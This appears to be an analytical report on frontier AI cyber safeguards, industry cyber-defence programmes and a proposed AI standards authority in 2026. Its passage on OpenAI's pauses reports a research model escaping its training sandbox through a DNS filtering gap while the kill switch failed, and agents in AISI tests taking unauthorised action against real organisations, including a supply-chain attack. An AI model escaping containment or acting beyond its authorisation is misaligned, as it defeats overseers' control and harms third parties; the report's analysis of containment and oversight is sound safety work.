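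The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy ran from 10 to 13 November. On 17 November OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. In it, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, Critical for cybersecurity. AISI published its results on 1 December.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with stricter limits on risky cybersecurity help. Approved security specialists can apply through Daybreak, its trusted-access programme, for a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI still monitors how they use it. According to Thesis9, OpenAI also vets people more closely if they want broader access.

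AISI's test supports the rating, but AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test does not show whether they are strong enough for a Critical model. FAR.AI found in July that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks, but that was a weaker model. The case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra therefore depends on how well its own safeguards work. The Zero Energy results received most of the attention, but they are not evidence of how well those safeguards work.

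Anthropic took a similar approach eight days before OpenAI. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November, announced the release of one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

A hospital security engineer might want to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its scanning equipment. Fable might refuse to write the attack code, while Mythos would help if the hospital had been approved. The two names make this difference clearer to customers than OpenAI's single name with several levels of access. Both companies still need safeguards that resist jailbreaks, since anyone who got past Fable's would have most of what Mythos offers. They must also choose trusted customers well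 and stop criminals from stealing those customers' accounts.

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had offered the public no version of Mythos Preview. It probably changed its approach because it had become more confident in its safeguards and because competitors' models had made withholding less useful. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, a customer whom Anthropic turned away could buy a strong model elsewhere. Anthropic presumably still considered the danger just as serious, since it still restricts the version with fewer safeguards.

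### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Axios reported the pause along with OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules after a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the breach did not involve Astra, which it had not yet released.

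The second pause came after an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. It escaped through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The kill switch meant to stop it also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

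Two protections had failed in the same incident, something layered safeguards are meant to make rare. If containment fails in one training run in 100 and the kill switch fails one time in 100, both should fail in only one run in 10,000, provided the failures are unrelated. But if a single mistake can disable both, or if nobody has tested the switch under realistic conditions, the true risk could be close to one in 100.

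AISI had a similar problem with its own tests. It disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others depend on). Testing a model's most dangerous abilities with safeguards off now requires containment nearly as good as a developer needs for training. For Zero Energy, AISI kept internet access off throughout.

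On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

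A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot affect anything outside its test environment. The company would support this with smaller claims: the environment has no internet connection, monitoring would detect an attempt to make one, and staff could stop the run before the model did any harm. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of a recent drill. A safety case written before 20 September might have contained all of these claims and still been wrong, so the reliability of a safety case depends heavily on how hard the company has tried to disprove its claims.

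OpenAI described its new process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The process has three stages, with a review before a model moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Training without live internet access, while OpenAI's strongest models keep looking for gaps in the containment |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Tests of whether the model follows its developers' intentions, and close monitoring of its behaviour |
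| Release to customers | Protections against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale |

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also stops work automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the five hours that the fastest Zero Energy run took. A fast switch is of little use if nobody notices the problem, which is the larger risk.

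Under the older approach, a company's main decision was whether to sell a finished model. With these reviews, OpenAI also has to decide, at an earlier stage, whether a model is safe enough for its own staff to use. But OpenAI still runs the reviews itself and can change the process when it likes.

### Which decisions followed from the frameworks

The written frameworks determined fairly little about release decisions, judged by whether a reader who knew the test results could have predicted those decisions from the documents.

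| Decision | What the written policy settled | What was left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Little, since its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold | Whether to release it, and who could use it |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical | The definition of Critical | How much evidence was enough |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | That a Critical model needs safeguards in development and on release | Which safeguards, how strong, and whom to trust |
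| Anthropic splits Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Little that is specific to cyber | Which requests Fable refuses and who can use Mythos |
| OpenAI pauses training | That a Critical model needs safeguards during development | When to stop and when to restart |

Anthropic's cyber tiers, which may have influenced its decisions on Mythos Preview and Fable, are in its separate legal framework. Readers of its better-known policy could not have predicted from it that Anthropic would withhold a model because of the model's hacking ability.

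OpenAI's Critical rating is the best example of a framework in use. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year earlier, said before release that it could not rule out that level, and strengthened its testing in response. When AISI later published its results, outsiders could compare them with the definition and see which parts of it the model may have met. They had no comparable standard for judging Anthropic's decision in April.

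In these cases, the companies were careful even though the decisions were left to their discretion. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than its policy required, and OpenAI stopped training runs that were valuable to it. But a company can reverse such a decision as freely as it made it, and future managers under more financial pressure might not make it at all.

The most important judgement in both November releases was whether the safeguards were strong enough, and neither company's policy sets a numerical threshold for this. OpenAI could add one to its framework by requiring, for example, that independent testers such as FAR.AI fail to break a Critical model's safeguards with a budget of $100,000 before the model goes on general sale. The figure would be arbitrary at first and would need to rise as attacks became cheaper, but a company that released a model that had failed the test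 would have to explain its decision.

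## April to December 2026: joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks

Each developer can decide alone whether to release a model that is good at hacking, but repairing all the software that such a model could attack takes thousands of software makers, volunteers and network operators. From April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of them special access to strong models. Later in the year, the two companies signed an open letter on cyber defence and issued a joint statement on cryptography.

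### Giving defenders a head start

Meserole told Congress in June that one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use new cyber capabilities first. This works only if software makers release fixes and their customers install them before attackers have an equally capable model.

Suppose a company that makes software for hospital equipment finds a serious flaw on 10 April and publishes a fix two weeks later. A large hospital installs the fix within days, but a small clinic with one part-time technician doesn't install it until October. If criminals obtain a comparable model in September, the clinic will still be vulnerable. It may be at risk as early as April, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the fix changed.

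Meserole pointed out that small, thinly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time, but that this will probably change as attackers automate more of the work.

The head start may also be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these developers could release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already caught up in April with GPT-5.5. The length of the head start therefore depends on the safeguards of every company that catches up, as well as on Anthropic's caution.

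### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

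Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. While testing the model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's result is the most convincing because its engineers also fixed all 271 flaws.

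Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table shows what had happened to the most serious flaws by 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated that serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic's staff | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
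| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked, at their request) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, though it often overrated its severity. Most of the delay came afterwards, and maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that many reports were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, that it had probably missed some unannounced fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

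Companies were faster at fixing flaws in their own code. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a publicly available model.

One open-source flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a criminal could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library now has a fix, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer or owner installs the new version.

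### Counting the repairs

By November the backlog had grown. According to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November, which was 11,813 more findings and 15 more fixes than on 8 September. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has tracked the project since April, thinks this "looks like a staggering failure".

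The comparison makes the project look worse than it is. The 37,966 findings probably include many that nobody had yet checked or reported to the maintainers who would have to fix them. The ledger also seems to miss repairs. Garrity himself counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish such entries with a fix.

At the end of November, Anthropic said it had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If Anthropic had reported all 5,087 to maintainers, this share is close to the 14% of serious flaws patched by May. Maintainers would then have patched many more flaws in those six months, but not a larger share of them.

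Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful project would also produce a low number, because defenders look for flaws early so that nobody exploits them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could still publish totals that outsiders can reconcile and has not yet done so.

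In October Anthropic tried to speed up reporting with a new service that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This removes one delay, but maintainers still have to check the reports themselves. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports about it. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, and its code has been scrutinized unusually closely for years, so other projects may benefit more from the service.

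Anthropic also plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline should lead software makers with spare staff to fix flaws faster. But a volunteer who receives ten serious reports at once and needs two weeks to fix each flaw would have fixed only two after 30 days, compared with six after 90.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026, security firms and large businesses joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and used the GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for using its models. Such grants help security teams search for flaws but do not pay technicians to install the fixes.

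In its April action plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI listed "Democratizing cyber defense" as the first of five pillars. Another was to preserve "visibility and control" over how people use its models. These aims conflict to some extent, because large groups are harder to vet than small ones. If OpenAI approved 50,000 people and its checks wrongly admitted one in 1,000, about 50 impostors would get a model that refuses fewer requests. At the same error rate, a programme with 200 members would probably admit none.

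OpenAI tries to manage this by vetting and monitoring users, and also by varying access from model to model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

### Coalitions or customer programmes

Both programmes are closer to customer programmes than to coalitions. In each, one company owns the model, chooses who may use it and sets the terms.

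Glasswing has more of the features of a coalition. Its members share methods, and people who use open-source software benefit without joining. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with reports. But in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access with fewer safeguards. Glasswing looks more like a product as part of this single scheme, which has three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

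This affects who gets protection first. If two firms make competing controllers for water pumps and Anthropic admits only one of them, the other firm's customers may have to wait months for the same repairs. Either programme can still do useful security work for the company's customers.

Separate programmes can also waste maintainers' time, because several teams may find the same flaw. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. A shared register of reported flaws would avoid some of this work, but anyone who stole it would have a list of unrepaired flaws.

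### The August open letter

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By early September the warning had more than 150 signatories, TechInformed reported. They included major banks, security firms and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had targeted in July.

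The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes requests of four groups:

- *Every organisation* should treat cyber defence with the urgency of a serious incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and add other protections where it cannot install a patch without interrupting an essential service.
- *Security firms and their technology partners* should test defences continuously against the strongest models, help operators of critical infrastructure to install tools, and share information about threats.
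- *Governments* should fund defence for essential services that lack money or staff, expand trusted-access programmes, coordinate the response to attacks and impose costs on attackers.
- *Frontier AI companies* should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help, and make it possible to trace what AI agents do.

These requests fit the problem well because they cover repair as well as discovery, with particular emphasis on hospitals and water utilities. But the signatories set no deadlines and pledged no money, and signing the letter did not commit a company to do anything.

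The letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. The AI companies could have turned these measures into a commitment, for example by promising to pay for security staff at 500 small water utilities by June 2027 and to report how many had fixed their most serious weaknesses.

John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, made a similar criticism in CPO Magazine. He thought only the call to share signs of an attack had "some teeth to it". He wanted the companies to do much more, since many of them earn billions from the security community.

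The signatories also did not ask any developer to delay a model. They said the worldwide spread of cyber abilities could be "a net positive", because no single company should control the future. This probably made the letter easier for competing developers to sign. It also means the letter puts most of the burden of adjusting on defenders.

Since then, the companies have mostly acted separately. Besides its new reporting service, Anthropic enlisted 11 firms in October to bring Claude to people who defend industrial equipment. It also launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which its *Security* page calls a long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on. Also in October, OpenAI published a policy paper on helping cyber defenders. These steps match what the letter asked of AI companies, but Anthropic had begun similar work months before it signed.

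### The December statement on cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that should take too long for anyone to solve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the attacks safely because they did not affect any system in use.

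On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

The two companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that will also resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The NSA cited disclosures by AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). In a separate statement, the government said there was no "immediate and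 widespread threat".

The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle used Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to back the government's call, but set no date for finishing the change. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed their discoveries and said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and finish the critical systems sooner.

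They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This gives attackers less to work with but makes planning harder for everyone else. A bank that does not know which algorithm is weak has to replace all its older cryptography or guess which to replace first. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness is now best measured by how easily an organisation can switch algorithms. Even after a switch, an attacker who recorded earlier messages might still be able to read them if a weakness affects encryption.

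The two rivals could agree on this fairly easily because neither gave up much of an advantage. Both rely on the same cryptography and have to replace it anyway, and neither had to delay a model. The government also gave them a common point of contact, so they could coordinate without having to show each other their findings. They have not said whether they shared them. Outsiders also cannot tell how quickly the companies worked, because the dates of discovery are secret.

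Both companies also said they were changing their products by strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company that did this alone might lose some legitimate researchers to its rival, so it helps that both are doing it.

It is harder to reconcile with the companies' defence of their own research. They argue that cryptography earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. If their public models refuse to help with this research, independent cryptographers could lose a tool that the companies' own researchers still have. Giving those cryptographers trusted access would reduce the problem, provided the companies did not reject people who might embarrass them.

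### The four efforts compared

| Effort | Members | What they share | What binds them | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic by June | A strong model, tools and methods for finding flaws | Anthropic's security requirements and terms of access | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by members by May; 629 open-source flaws confirmed as patched by the end of November |
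| Trusted Access for Cyber | Security firms, businesses and specialists approved by OpenAI | Models for security work | OpenAI's vetting and monitoring | $10 million in grants offered, which measures effort and not repairs |
| August open letter | Over 100 organisations at first, over 150 by early September | A warning and a list of requests | Nothing beyond their reputations | No targets to measure against |
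| December cryptography statement | Anthropic and OpenAI | A public warning, after each had told the US government | A public promise to change their own systems by the first half of 2027 | None yet, as the deadline is still to come |

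## July to December 2026: the plan for an industry standards authority

None of these joint efforts set a common safety standard for the models themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally supervised body that would test every leading developer's models against a common standard. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to set up such a body without federal supervision. They had not announced a launch by early December.

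### From an essay to a draft order

Hassabis modelled the proposed authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* sets out his plan in two stages. Developers would first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, and the new authority would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

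The developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Recent events had given developers a commercial reason to want one, because a company can plan around a 30-day test much more easily than around an order that arrives without warning. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government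 had vetted.

Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, similar to the agency that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. But Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favoured outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

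The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both writers were summarising the same article from the technology news site The Information, and that article relied on unnamed sources. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, as Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating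 their own standards body*.

### The reported plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

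Most other known details come from unnamed people. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's summary, the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

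In the same summary, 李 describes five jobs for the authority:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors
- setting the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation

Several of these would address weaknesses in the current system. A testing standard could, for example, set a minimum number of attempts on a cyber range. Incident rules could cover near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. Someone outside the company could also say which reading of a sentence in its framework was right when the company and its critics disagreed, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did in February.

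The working group was also considering people to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. Christiano's role advising the government's testing centre would be useful, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the authority would need a rule on whether someone in that position could help judge an OpenAI model.

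### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

A firm that buys and sells securities for the American public must, with few exceptions, belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules on how its members treat customers and keep records, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of these rules. FINRA's staff examine firms, can demand documents and testimony, and can bring disciplinary cases, which can end in a fine, suspension or expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

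A developer in a dispute with the planned authority could leave and keep selling its models. By contrast, if a brokerage refuses to hand over sales staff's emails that FINRA's examiners demand, FINRA can move to expel it, and an expelled firm generally cannot continue in the business.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Undecided |
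| Rules | Written by FINRA, mostly with SEC approval | Tests written by the body, with federal agencies involved in national security testing | Standards written by the authority |
| Inspection | Staff can demand records and testimony | Review of each frontier model up to 30 days before release | Third-party tests and accredited auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
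| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Funding | Mostly the industry | Mostly the industry | Not reported, but presumably the industry |
| Board | More public members than industry ones | Majority independent | Undecided |

The authority could put some pressure on developers even without legal powers. It could publish the names of developers that fail its tests, and large customers could write its standards into their contracts. A hospital group, for example, might refuse to buy any model without a certificate. But this pressure works only if customers care more about the certificate than about having the best model, and a developer that expects to fail may never apply.

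Hassabis's second stage would need the government's help, because a private body can't close the American market to anyone. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that even FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The companies can begin without supervision, but they would probably have to accept supervision for the authority's decisions to bind a developer that disagreed.

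An authority with strong powers can also fail. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was under FINRA's jurisdiction, but neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. Examiners of AI models would have a harder job in one respect, because accountants have agreed methods, while the Council on Foreign Relations paper says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". The paper also says that certifying a model at one moment is of limited use if the system then changes.

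### Which models would count

The first round of evaluations in the reported plan would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models. The standards could apply to them later if their models were capable enough. Hassabis wanted the rules to apply to any frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether people could download it.

The authority's benchmarks would determine who qualifies, and it could set them in two ways. It could choose a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to take over the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview first beat in April. Or it could keep raising the level so that only the best few models qualify. Hassabis wanted regular updates "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which could mean either.

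The choice between a fixed and a rising level matters greatly for open models, which were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. A fixed level would require testing for any open model as capable as Mythos Preview, whenever it appeared. If the level rose, such a model released a year later might escape testing because it was no longer among the most capable, even though its developer could not recall it once people had downloaded it. A fixed level, changed only when defences improve or the tests turn out to be wrong, therefore seems safer.

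It would also bring in more developers as training becomes cheaper, and testing takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget. If a full review costs $3 million in computing and staff time, that equals 0.3% of the training cost of a $1 billion model, but 10% for a $30 million model. A 30-day wait also hurts a company with one product more than one with many.

Hassabis proposed exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a seat on the board. The exemption would protect most start-ups and university laboratories, but not a small company that builds one very capable model. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, so the largest companies would pay for most of the testing.

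Some people in the industry also fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, according to 李, because competitors will have to meet standards they had little chance to shape. For instance, if the founders required every developer to monitor its users' accounts, no developer of a downloadable model could comply. The rule would have a real safety purpose, because criminals prefer models that nobody monitors, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. The authority would be more credible if it set a required result, such as a limit on how much a model helps a novice attacker, and let each developer decide how to meet it.

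Meta and Nvidia had their own interests in opposing new rules. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so anything that slowed its customers' work could reduce its sales.

### Testers and auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some. Some members of the group thought the center had too few resources for its growing workload and wanted further tests in addition to the center's. The two bodies' roles were still unclear.

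Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out in a Council on Foreign Relations paper that companies now grant access as they choose, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A private tester could improve on this if members of the authority promised access to every frontier model in advance, so that a company could not withdraw access when it expected a bad result.

Government testers would still have to do the work that draws on classified knowledge, and a test might produce secret findings. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and the other two also warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A sensible division would leave weapons tests to the government and have the authority set the standard for everything else, including how hard testers must try.

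The need for auditors became more urgent on 29 September, when the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator but signed this voluntary accord.

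In November, Avani Desai asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Accreditation by the planned authority could help, although auditors would then depend on the developers for both their licences and their fees.

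The authority will probably come too late for the first audits. Officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, explains that this deadline is 31 December and that the companies have until January for their control standards and board reviews. They may therefore hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors will check.

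### The argument over self-policing

Critics object mainly that the companies would be judging themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the leading companies' intentions need to match the public interest, and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving their models. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current AI race would reduce the harm. Both were responding to the White House accord, but their objections apply at least as strongly to an authority that the companies run.

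A veteran of work connected with the Frontier Model Forum, whom 李 does not name, also worried that companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. The same three companies already work on standards through the Forum. The main difference would be that the new authority could evaluate a member's model and say that it had failed. If it never does so in public, it will be hard to distinguish from the Forum.

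Supporters reply that an industry body can start sooner and adapt faster. Hassabis wanted to update the tests perhaps every three months, which a legislature could not do. Most of the people who know how to run the tests work for the developers. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes many founders and investors as delighted with the accord because the White House was leaving them alone, so their support is weak evidence that self-policing will be strict.

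Supporters also see voluntary rules as a first step toward legislation. The accord acknowledges that Congress might later turn its measures into law, and a government could be more confident adopting a standard that had worked for a year than one it had invented. The danger is that officials will treat the voluntary body as a reason to wait. If the White House did tell the companies to agree among themselves first, this had already happened in a small way.

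Two alternatives would give the government a larger role from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal minimum standards for the frameworks that companies publish (ARI 2026). Companies would keep their own frameworks but could no longer choose a lax threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, much as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies before decisions were final, as inspectors do at big banks and nuclear plants.

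Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about who would pay for an authority modelled on FINRA, though they don't reject the model. They compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA gives its public governors a majority, but even they can develop conflicts of interest over time. They therefore propose splitting the work that the authority might otherwise combine into three jobs, which are defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment and doing the evaluations. Under their proposal, no money from AI companies would fund the definition of safety, but the companies could pay for shared equipment through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons.

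An authority that used its founders' money to write its safety standards would fail this test from the start. Writing the standards would cost far less than running the tests, and a charitable foundation or a government grant could pay for it without taking over the rest of the plan.

The authors also doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept international standards from an American body funded by American companies. Hassabis hoped the body would lead to such standards, and foreign members on the committee that writes them would help.

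### Why the nuclear operators' institute worked

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and give the plant a rating. The institute keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, who can see whose plants are doing badly.

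Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. Some of the credit belongs to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also tightened its rules after the accident, but the institute is widely regarded as one of the more successful cases of an industry policing itself.

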